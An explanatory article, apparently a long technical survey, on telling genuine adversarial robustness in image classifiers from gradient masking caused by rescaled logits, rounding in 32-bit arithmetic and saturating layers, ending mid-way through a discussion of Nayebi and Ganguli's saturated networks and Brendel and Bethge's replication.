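# Telling genuine adversarial robustness from rescaled gradients in normalizing and sparsifying layers

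## Adversarial examples, gradients and decision boundaries

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The original and the changed picture can look identical to a person, yet the network labels only the original correctly. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the wider field back to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by editing spam e-mails. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and constructed such examples for every network and image they tried. The problem was still under study in 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from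 Small Adversarial Perturbations* appeared.

Networks with saturating, normalizing or sparsifying layers often withstand attacks that follow the gradient, the derivative that shows an attacker how to change each pixel. A saturating layer flattens out for large inputs, a normalizing layer divides each unit's response by the pooled activity of a group of units, and a sparsifying layer sets most of its units to zero. Such a layer may make the network more robust by moving the decision boundary, where the network changes its answer, farther from the input. Or it may only make the gradient too small or too misleading to follow, in which case the network is no more robust because the same images still fool it.

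### Budgets, margins and boundaries

An attacker adds a small perturbation, δ, to the original image, x, to produce x + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of δ that the attacker may use, and it is always stated with a norm, which is a way of measuring size. The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

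The choice of norm affects which perturbations count as small. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour images with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 1. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, test most CIFAR-10 defenses at an l-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by that much produces a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 1.7. Changing two values from 0 to 1 gives a smaller l2 norm, about 1.4, but an l-infinity norm of 1, far over the budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledge that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

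On the side of the classifier, the basic quantity is the logit, the score z_i(x) that the network gives class i before a final function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. If y is the correct class, the logit margin is

m(x) = z_y(x) − max z_j(x), with the maximum over all j ≠ y.

The margin is a difference between scores. It is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The boundary distance of an input is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. This distance is measured in the space of images, and knowing either quantity is not enough to determine the other.

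Szegedy and colleagues tried to measure the distance to the decision boundary by finding the smallest perturbation, in the l2 norm, that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. This is hard to compute exactly, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimizer. For one of their networks, which had two hidden layers and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, perturbations with a root-mean-square change of about 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a larger change, caused the same network no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. The boundary is therefore close only in rare directions, and an attacker who guesses at random will mostly miss them.

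Most evaluations report a single figure, robust accuracy, which is ideally the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Checking every perturbation is intractable in general, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, so evaluators run a particular attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A better attack can lower it, but the figure alone doesn't show by how much.

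### Two attacks that follow the gradient

During training, a loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the network does on image x with true label y. Training adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to push the loss up. The input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and the ordinary training machinery computes it in a single backward pass. (The term also covers the derivative of a class score with respect to the input.)

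Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that a rule as crude as the fast gradient sign method works because networks behave in a largely linear way. Consider a single linear score, the sum of n pixel values weighted by a vector w whose entries have average magnitude m. The worst perturbation within an l-infinity budget ε is ε · sign(w), which shifts the score by ε · m · n. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, as in MNIST, an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the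 score moves by 3.92. The experiments are broadly consistent with this explanation. At ε = 0.25, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. For a deep network it is an extrapolation from one point, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as a method built for speed, with no promise of the smallest perturbation. The natural repair is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it at the centre of their work. In the general form that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example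 Defenses*, write down, the attacker starts at a random point x₀ within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · g),

where α is a step size and g is the gradient at xₜ, normalized to unit size. Under an l-infinity budget, g is the sign of the gradient, and Proj clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value. Under an l2 budget, g is the gradient divided by its own length, and Proj shrinks the total perturbation to length ε whenever it has grown longer. In both cases the attacker also keeps pixel values in their valid range.

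Both versions use only the gradient's direction, not its size. With exact arithmetic, an attacker would take the same steps if every entry of the gradient were a million times smaller. The attack can fail when small numbers round to zero or when the direction stops being informative.

How good is PGD? Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. On that basis they trained networks on PGD examples, choosing weights θ to solve

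min over θ of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

This is adversarial training, and it remains the baseline for other defenses. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. The evidence for their conjecture comes from fairly conventional networks, whose loss rises steadily as PGD proceeds, so the conjecture is not guaranteed to hold for a network with a layer that disrupts the gradient. They also acknowledge that isolated points of much higher loss might exist where following the gradient does not lead.

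### What a failed attack shows

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's architecture, weights and gradients. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or a different model trained for the same task. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a designer should assume the opponent knows how the system works. A model that truly resists white-box attackers also resists black-box ones, since an attacker can always ignore part of what they know, but resisting black-box attackers does not guarantee resistance to white-box ones.

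Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A successful attack produces an image, so anyone can check it by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier to see the wrong label. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defenses, relies on the fact that a break is trivial to score, while a defense is hard to evaluate even for experts.

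A failed attack does not guarantee that the region around an image contains no adversarial examples, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out. Suppose that PGD runs for a hundred steps and the label never changes. There may be no adversarial example within the budget. But the steps may also have been too large or too few, the search may have got stuck at a local maximum, or the gradient may have been zero from the start, so that the image never moved. Running many random trials does not settle the question either. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure in a system that fails once in a billion tries.

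PGD has broken many networks, so its failure against a new one is some evidence of robustness if the new network resembles the old ones. But researchers developed existing attacks and their settings for existing models, and a defense that consists of a new kind of layer differs from those models. Until somebody explains why the attack failed, the failure proves nothing about the decision boundary.

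### Masked gradients

Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term and gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. However, the attacker can build a smooth imitation of the classifier, find adversarial examples for the imitation, and use them against the original. Gradient rescaling is a narrower notion, in which the size of the input gradient changes but the decision boundary does not.

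Some networks develop masked gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when the design of the defense makes masking inevitable, and they distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, which can happen when an operation has no useful derivative or the computation is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code changes only in jumps as the pixel value rises, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere.

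Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Stochastic activation pruning, a defense, drops units at random on every run, so a gradient from one run reflects only the units kept in that run.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations. PixelDefend passes each image through a long clean-up procedure before classification, and the backward pass has to multiply a long chain of derivatives, whose product can shrink to nothing or blow up. (The usual remedies are to substitute a smooth function on the backward pass, known as BPDA, and to average the gradient over the random choices, known as EOT.)

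When a saturated unit's gradient is so close to zero that the computer cannot represent it accurately, the problem counts as shattering in this scheme, even though it sounds like vanishing.

To see how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine peer-reviewed papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, a defense on MNIST, partly, with a 45% success rate. The other two papers used forms of adversarial training, and their claims stood. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, with 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The other kept only about 15% at half that budget. The sample is small, and one of the seven methods was meant to characterize adversarial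 examples, not to defend against them.

Evaluation habits improved after that, but the results mostly did not. By 2020 nearly every new defense came with an adaptive attack, which its creators had designed against that particular defense. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen such defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using only known techniques. They stress that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have bypassed over 50 defenses from top venues. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still lists gradient masking as a recurring pitfall for which no unified procedure exists. Given this record, a new layer that stops PGD warrants suspicion at first.

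### The appeal to the brain

Researchers hope that saturating, normalizing and sparsifying layers will make networks more robust, partly because the brain appears to use all three and perturbations that fool networks generally do not fool people. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, start from the linear explanation above. They point out that real neurons do not simply add up thousands of weak inputs. The branches that receive those inputs act more like switches, either well below threshold or saturated, so a small disturbance has trouble getting through. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, observe that neurons inhibit their neighbours in the retina and in nearly every layer of the visual cortex, while standard networks have no such connections within a layer.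 In artificial networks this inhibition usually takes the form of normalization, according to *ConwayNet* (2026). The biological model is divisive normalization. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, recount that neuroscientists introduced it to explain responses in the cat's visual cortex that linear models could not. Layers that keep only their strongest units similarly descend from circuit models of the 1980s. These biological parallels are a reason to try such layers, but they are not evidence about where the layers' decision boundaries lie. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks and traced the failure of the attacks to numerical limits in the gradient computation. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense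 by k-Winners-Take-All*, wanted adversarial examples that are "evasive rather than eliminated", and did not set out to move the boundary.

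## How a layer can change gradients without changing decisions

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so every image keeps its label and the decision boundary doesn't move. But it does change the gradients, and an attack that relies on them can start to fail.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, ran this experiment on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They changed only the temperature, a constant that divides the logits before the softmax, so that the model assigned a probability close to 1 to every answer it gave. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug, which alters characters. The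 two versions of the model give the same answer on every possible review, so any altered review that one misclassifies, the other does too. Accuracy under attack rose only because the attacks failed to find more of these reviews.

### Rescaling the margin

The factor need not be constant. Let s(x) be any positive function of the image, and let the new logits be s(x) · z_i(x). For a given image the factor is the same for all classes, so the predicted class is the same everywhere. The new margin is M(x) = s(x) · m(x), and by the product rule

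∇M = s∇m + m∇s.

If s is constant, ∇s is zero and the gradient changes only in size. If s varies, the second term adds a component along ∇s, which may be unrelated to where the boundary lies, so the gradient generally changes direction. On the boundary, m = 0, so the second term vanishes and the gradient again points along ∇m.

The ratio of the second term's length to the first's is (m/‖∇m‖) · ‖∇ ln s‖. The factor m/‖∇m‖ is roughly the distance to the boundary, as the next derivation shows. So the gradient's direction changes a lot when s changes by a large fraction over that distance, and very little when s is nearly constant.

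Suppose an image has only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier has margin m = x₁. The decision boundary is the line x₁ = 0, so an image at (1, 0) is 1 unit away from it. If a layer multiplies the margin by s = exp(3x₂), the gradient of the rescaled margin M = sm at that image is (1, 3). An attacker who moves against this gradient starts out moving mostly parallel to the boundary. In tiny steps, the attacker follows a curved path that reaches the boundary at (0, −1.5), about 1.8 units from the start.

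Other factors can reverse the gradient or make it zero. With s = exp(−2x₁), every label is the same as in the plain classifier, but the slope of M along x₁ is (1 − 2x₁) · exp(−2x₁). At x₁ = 1 this slope is negative, so an attacker who follows the gradient to lower the margin moves away from the boundary. At x₁ = 0.5 the slope is zero, so the attacker doesn't move.

So far the factor has been on the logits, but most of these layers are deeper in the network. A factor on a hidden layer reaches the logits unchanged only if doubling the input to the later layers doubles their output. Linear layers have this property if they add no constant (no bias), and so does the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) use this property in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* to argue that, if biases are ignored, one factor on the logits can replace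 a factor at every layer. If there are biases, or if the factor differs between units, as it can in divisive normalization, the decision boundary may move and the labels may change.

### A distance estimate in which the scale cancels

Close to x, the margin is approximately linear: m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ. Within a budget ε, the most an attacker can subtract from it is ε · ‖∇m(x)‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that limits δ. For an l-infinity budget the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and for an l2 budget it is the ordinary Euclidean length. The margin reaches zero when the budget is

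d(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖_q.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces an attack that uses this ratio. The attack computes the ratio for each wrong class, steps to the estimated boundary of the nearest one, and repeats from there, while pulling back towards the original image to keep the perturbation small.

Suppose the margin is 10 and the gradient norm is 100, which gives an estimated distance of 0.1. Dividing all logits by 1,000 reduces the margin to 0.01 and the gradient norm to 0.1, so the estimate is still 0.1. A constant factor always cancels like this, and Croce and Hein prove that their attack returns the same adversarial example whatever the constant. A small gradient norm on its own is therefore no evidence of robustness, but it would be some evidence if the margin had stayed at 10 while the gradient shrank.

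If s varies with the input, it does not cancel, and the ratio becomes m/‖∇m + m∇ ln s‖_q, which can overestimate or underestimate the distance to the boundary. For the two-pixel image at (1, 0), the factor exp(3x₂) gives an l2 estimate of 0.32 when the true distance is 1. The factor exp(−2x₁) gives an infinite estimate at x₁ = 0.5, where the true distance is 0.5. The estimate improves near the boundary because the term m∇ ln s shrinks, but it is still an extrapolation from one point. A guarantee requires a limit on the gradient throughout a region, which a Lipschitz bound provides.

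### When an attack depends on the gradient's size

Since PGD normally follows only the gradient's direction, pure rescaling of the gradient cannot affect it in exact arithmetic. There is a catch when the attack maximizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p_y, where p_i is the softmax probability of class i. Its input gradient is

∇ₓL = Σ p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y), with the sum over all j ≠ y.

This gradient is, up to a factor, a weighted average of the directions towards the wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by a constant s changes the weights. Large logits put nearly all the weight on the runner-up class, while very small ones spread it evenly, so the attack does not target any one class. With more than two classes, even a constant s can therefore change the direction of this gradient, although it cannot change the direction of ∇m. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing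 Adversarial Defenses* (2022) varied the multiplier from 10⁻³ to 10³ and found that accuracy under PGD changed markedly.

Logits that are too large or too close together can both weaken a gradient attack. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared 19 models and found four whose robust accuracy fell by more than 7% when stronger attacks replaced standard PGD. One had such large logits that the loss rounded to zero. Squeezing the logits into a narrow range also hindered attacks, because the loss then barely changed from step to step. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) strengthened PGD against another defense by multiplying the defense's logits by 10. Overly large logits would need to be divided instead.

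Some attacks depend on the gradient's size. The simplest take a fixed step along the raw gradient, x + α∇ₓL, so a gradient a thousand times smaller makes every step a thousand times shorter. Gupta and Ajanthan tested such an l2 attack on a CIFAR-10 network that stores each weight as one of only two values. The network kept 55.68% accuracy, but only 0.05% when they repeated the attack with a single well-chosen multiplier on the logits. Their l-infinity attack uses only the gradient's signs, yet the multiplier also reduced accuracy under that attack, from 26.98% to zero. They conclude that gradient entries which had been zero became nonzero. That is probably right, though with ten classes the multiplier also changes how much each class's logit contributes to the gradient, which could account for part of the drop.

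The Adam optimizer, which many attackers use instead of plain steps, divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its size, so the scale mostly cancels. It also adds a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, to the denominator to avoid division by zero. For a steady gradient entry g, the step is then proportional to |g|/(|g| + 10⁻⁸). *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) analyses this formula for training, but the arithmetic is the same for an attacker who adjusts pixels. Under cross-entropy, g shrinks roughly like e^−m as the margin m grows. If the other factors in the gradient are near 1, the steps begin to shorten at a margin of about ln(10⁸) ≈ 18.4, and at a margin of 23 they have about 1% of their normal length.

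Shrinking the logits can also cause attacks that trade distance against success to fail. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* minimizes ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f is the lead that the highest-scoring other class has over the attacker's chosen class, cut off at zero. Moving a short distance t raises the first term by t and lowers the second by at most c · t · ‖∇f‖_q, so it reduces the total only if c · ‖∇f‖_q exceeds 1. If a layer shrinks the logits a thousandfold, c has to grow a thousandfold to compensate. Even for an ordinary MNIST network, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and the recommended procedure finds c by binary search. If the search stops while c is still too small, the optimizer leaves the image almost unchanged and the network looks robust.

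### Cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic

The remaining way for rescaling to defeat an attack is numerical, and it affects sign-based attacks as well. Suppose that the correct class leads a single serious rival, class j, by a margin m, and that the other classes are negligible. The softmax gives them the probabilities

p_y = 1/(1 + e^−m) and p_j = e^−m/(1 + e^−m).

The derivative of the loss is p_y − 1 with respect to the correct logit and p_j with respect to the rival logit. Mathematically, these are equal and opposite.

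A 32-bit number holds 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between 1 and the next number is 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Adding less than half that gap to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1. The term e^−m falls below half the gap once the margin m exceeds 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. At m = 17, e^−m is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, so the denominator rounds to 1, p_y is exactly 1, and both the correct-class term (1 − 1) and the loss are zero. Barron and colleagues also put this threshold at 16.6. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, give 23 ln 2, about 16, because they compare e^−m with the whole gap.

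The rival's term stays nonzero because the computer never has to add its small numerator to 1. In 32-bit floating point, numbers keep full precision down to 2⁻¹²⁶, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a margin of 87. Smaller values are stored as subnormal numbers, which lose digits as they shrink and end at 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or a margin of 103. Some hardware replaces subnormal numbers with zero, so the remaining gradient disappears at a margin between 87 and 103, depending on the hardware.

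| Margin | Exact size of both terms (about) | Correct-class term in 32 bits | Rival's term in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 17 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 95 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴² | 0 | subnormal or 0 |
| 105 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0 | 0 |

These thresholds apply to the logits. The gradient then passes back through all the earlier layers to the pixels, and small weights in those layers can make it vanish sooner.

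Between 17 and 87 the attacker still has a gradient, but part of it is missing. The exact input gradient is p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y), and the computer returns p_j ∇z_j. An attack that follows it raises the rival's logit without trying to lower the correct one. If brightening some pixel raises both logits equally, the exact gradient has a zero there, while the computed one directs the attacker to brighten it. Normalizing the gradient cannot repair this, because the signs themselves can be wrong. Rounding has turned a change of scale into a change of direction. (In a two-class network whose logits are exact mirror images, the direction survives.)

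*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports gradients that vanish completely in ordinary, undefended networks, which were trained to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. For one image the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8. The other class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, a subnormal number, but the computed value was zero, and so was the whole gradient. For another image, with a margin of 36.6, the gradient was nonzero.

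The zero gradients concealed decision boundaries at different distances, depending on the training data. One ResNet-20 was trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles. Under a cross-entropy attack, it scored 100% even at an l-infinity budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked the difference between the logits instead, accuracy fell to zero at that budget but was still 100% at 8/255, so the boundary was some way off. A second ResNet-20, whose training data included ambiguous marks, scored 30% under cross-entropy at 8/255 and zero under the logit difference at only 4/255, so its boundary was very close.

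Changing the number format only moves the thresholds. Barron and colleagues report that with 64-bit numbers the correct-class term disappears at a margin of 36.7. In the 16-bit format bf16, it disappears at 5.5, when the network is only 99.6% confident. To avoid this, they compute the term as −e^−m/(1 + e^−m), which never subtracts 1 from a number close to 1.

Attackers usually rescale the logits instead. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, did this against a defense that had raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. With two other small changes, their attack succeeded on 96.4% of images. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, divide the logits by the current gap between the top two and treat that divisor as a constant when they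 differentiate. This removes a change of size, but not any rotation caused by a varying s.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replace the loss with the difference of logits ratio, which is −m divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Any positive factor s(x) cancels in this ratio, even if it varies with x, so it does not affect the gradient. But the new loss is itself a margin multiplied by a varying positive function, one over the gap, so it can also rotate the gradient. In Gupta and Ajanthan's tests, it lowered the two-valued network's accuracy under PGD from 26.98% to zero. Against an adversarially trained network with ordinary weights, it did slightly worse than cross-entropy, leaving 49.73% accuracy where cross-entropy left 48.73%.

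### Three ways a gradient can mislead

A layer can shrink a gradient, make it point in the wrong direction, or make it accurate only in a tiny region around the image, all without moving the decision boundary.

When only the gradient's size is lost, its direction is still useful, but the computer or the optimizer can't work with it. Restoring the scale then makes the attack effective again, as it did against the two-valued network. If the decision boundary really is farther away, rescaling helps the attack little. On the adversarially trained network, a similar adjustment lowered accuracy under attack only from 48.73% to 47.17%. The multiplier must be chosen carefully, because dividing that network's logits by 10 weakened the attack and raised accuracy to 61.27%.

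An attacker can still follow a rotated gradient, but it does not give the shortest route to the boundary, and multiplying it by a constant does not correct its direction. The rotation may come from a varying scale factor s, from rounding, or from random choices that change the gradient's direction on every run. To distinguish this rotation from a real shift of the boundary, one can follow a straight line from the image to an image of another class and find where the label first changes. That point depends only on the labels, so a real shift can move it but no positive s can.

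Third, a gradient may be correct at a point but useless a short step away. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructs an example by rounding every pixel value up to the next of 255 equal steps before it enters an ordinary network. The values of a standard 8-bit image already lie on those steps, so all such images keep their labels, yet the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow then replaces each jump with a steep ramp one-fifth as wide as the step. This makes the function continuous, and its slope relative to the original pixel value is zero on four-fifths of the range and five on the rest. Both are correct derivatives, but neither predicts what happens over a whole step, where the average slope is one. An attacker can avoid this problem by comparing the margin at points several steps apart. If the boundary has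 really moved outward, the margin stays positive over those longer distances.

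## Saturating activations and saturated outputs

A sigmoid unit's gradient can be accurate at a point but fail to predict the unit's output a short distance away. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and shrinks towards zero on both sides. Suppose a unit responds to one pixel value x with σ(100(x − 0.5)). At x = 0.7 the sigmoid's input is 20, and its output is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed slope is then zero, so an attacker who follows the gradient does not change the pixel, even though lowering x by 0.25 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.007.

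A unit can saturate in two ways. Both make its slope tiny, but only one makes the unit harder to switch. If the unit's input is h = w · x + b, the smallest l-infinity perturbation that brings h to its threshold of 0 has size |h|/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Training can increase this distance by moving the threshold away from the images. It can also multiply w and b by a large number, which raises the unit's gain but leaves the distance unchanged.

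The backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so two sigmoid layers with slopes of 10⁻⁹ shrink the gradient by a factor of 10¹⁸. A ReLU sets the gradient to zero when its input is negative and passes it on unchanged when its input is positive. When the ReLUs are active, the softmax after them can still shrink the gradient, because the derivative of the loss underflows once the logit margin is large.

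### Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli took their idea from dendrites, the switch-like branches of real neurons, where active ion channels allow only about 10 to 100 inputs to add up linearly. If adversarial examples come from adding up many small changes, such a limit should help. In the earlier MNIST example, where 784 pixels shifted the score by 3.92, 100 pixels would shift it by only 0.5. But Nayebi and Ganguli trained ordinary networks to saturate without building in this limit, and in the fully connected ones each first-layer unit still adds up all the pixels.

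To make the units saturate, they added a penalty to the training loss, which Goroshin and LeCun had devised for networks that learn to reproduce their own input:

λ · Σ φ_c(h), with the sum over all units in all layers.

Here h is a unit's input, and φ_c(h) is its distance from the nearest region where the activation function is flat. A ReLU is flat below zero, so φ_c(h) = max(0, h). A sigmoid is never perfectly flat, so Nayebi and Ganguli used its slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), as the penalty. Training therefore minimized one of the factors in the gradient that FGSM depends on. They increased λ gradually from zero and applied the penalty even to the layer that feeds the softmax.

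They trained two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and a convolutional network (CNN) on MNIST, and attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 0.25. For comparison, they also trained networks on FGSM examples. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered test images, then under attack.

| Training | Sigmoid MLP | ReLU MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% / 0% | 98.1% / 0.41% | 99.35% / 5.62% |
| On FGSM examples | 92.27% / 81.71% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 99.32% / 83.83% |
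| Saturated | 97.01% / 94.43% | 95.24% / 94.59% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

The saturated CNN was trained without adversarial examples, but it still did far better than the CNN trained with them. The attack lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A drop this small could mean that the decision boundary is far from the images, but it would also occur if most gradients were zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM would return images with zero gradients unchanged.

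Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks. They used Adam to push images towards a chosen wrong class, and in one extreme case ran it for 30 million steps without success. They also tried L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss. L-BFGS always fooled the ordinary network, usually within one or two steps, but mostly failed against the saturated network even after 1,000 steps.

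### The geometric argument for real robustness

The case for real robustness did not rest only on failed attacks. Nayebi and Ganguli also measured how fast the output probabilities change as the image changes, using the Fisher information metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. With two classes and a margin m, a small change dm moves the output by

dl = √(p(1 − p)) · |dm|,

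where p is the probability of the correct class. They followed dl along a straight line from a confidently classified image of one digit to an image of another. In the ordinary network dl varied smoothly. In the saturated network it stayed near zero, with sharp peaks where the predicted class switched. They inferred that an image could move a long way without changing the output much, and that this probably protected the network from gradient attacks.

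Rescaling the logits produces the same picture. If we multiply both logits by 20, dl per unit of the original margin rises from 0.5 to 10 on the decision boundary and falls from 0.44 to 0.0009 where the original margin was 1. The smooth hump becomes a sharp peak in the same place. The peak shows where the boundary is along that line, but the line leads to another digit, and adversarial perturbations follow much rarer and shorter paths.

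Nayebi and Ganguli also examined the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. Its singular values measure how strongly the logits respond to changes in different directions. Where the predicted class switched, several singular values grew in the ordinary network, but only one grew in the saturated network. They argue that this leaves an attacker fewer directions to exploit, but an attacker needs only one. The margin of a two-class linear classifier, for example, responds only to changes along its weight vector, and FGSM exploits that direction.

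They also found that the hidden layers of saturated networks kept different digits farther apart, and suggested that crossing between them would take larger perturbations. But gain alone can increase this separation. If a sigmoid unit outputs 0.4 for one digit and 0.6 for another, the squared difference is 0.04. Raising the gain enough pushes the outputs to nearly 0 and 1, and the squared difference to nearly 1, although the unit's output still crosses 0.5 at the same images.

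The argument from the weights is better, because it does concern boundary distance. The saturated networks had many weights near zero and a few very large ones. Nayebi and Ganguli consider a linear classifier that compares an input with two prototypes, w₁ and w₂, at right angles to each other. If the input is w₁ itself, FGSM changes the answer once

ε > ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁.

For weight vectors of a given Euclidean length, concentrating the weight in a few entries shrinks the denominator, so the attacker needs a larger budget. In simulations, the required budget, relative to the typical size of an input entry, was almost 40% higher with concentrated random weights than with normally distributed ones. With weights drawn from a layer of the saturated network, it was up to 300% higher than with weights from the same layer of the ordinary network. Rescaling the weights doesn't change this relative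 budget, so it can't explain the increases. However, the simulated input is large in the same few positions as the weights, which may not be true of real digits, and the calculation doesn't give a distance for the trained networks.

### Brendel and Bethge's replication

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge responded within weeks in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own saturated MLPs with the same penalty. The weights and activations were distributed similarly to those in the original networks, and FGSM again failed against them.

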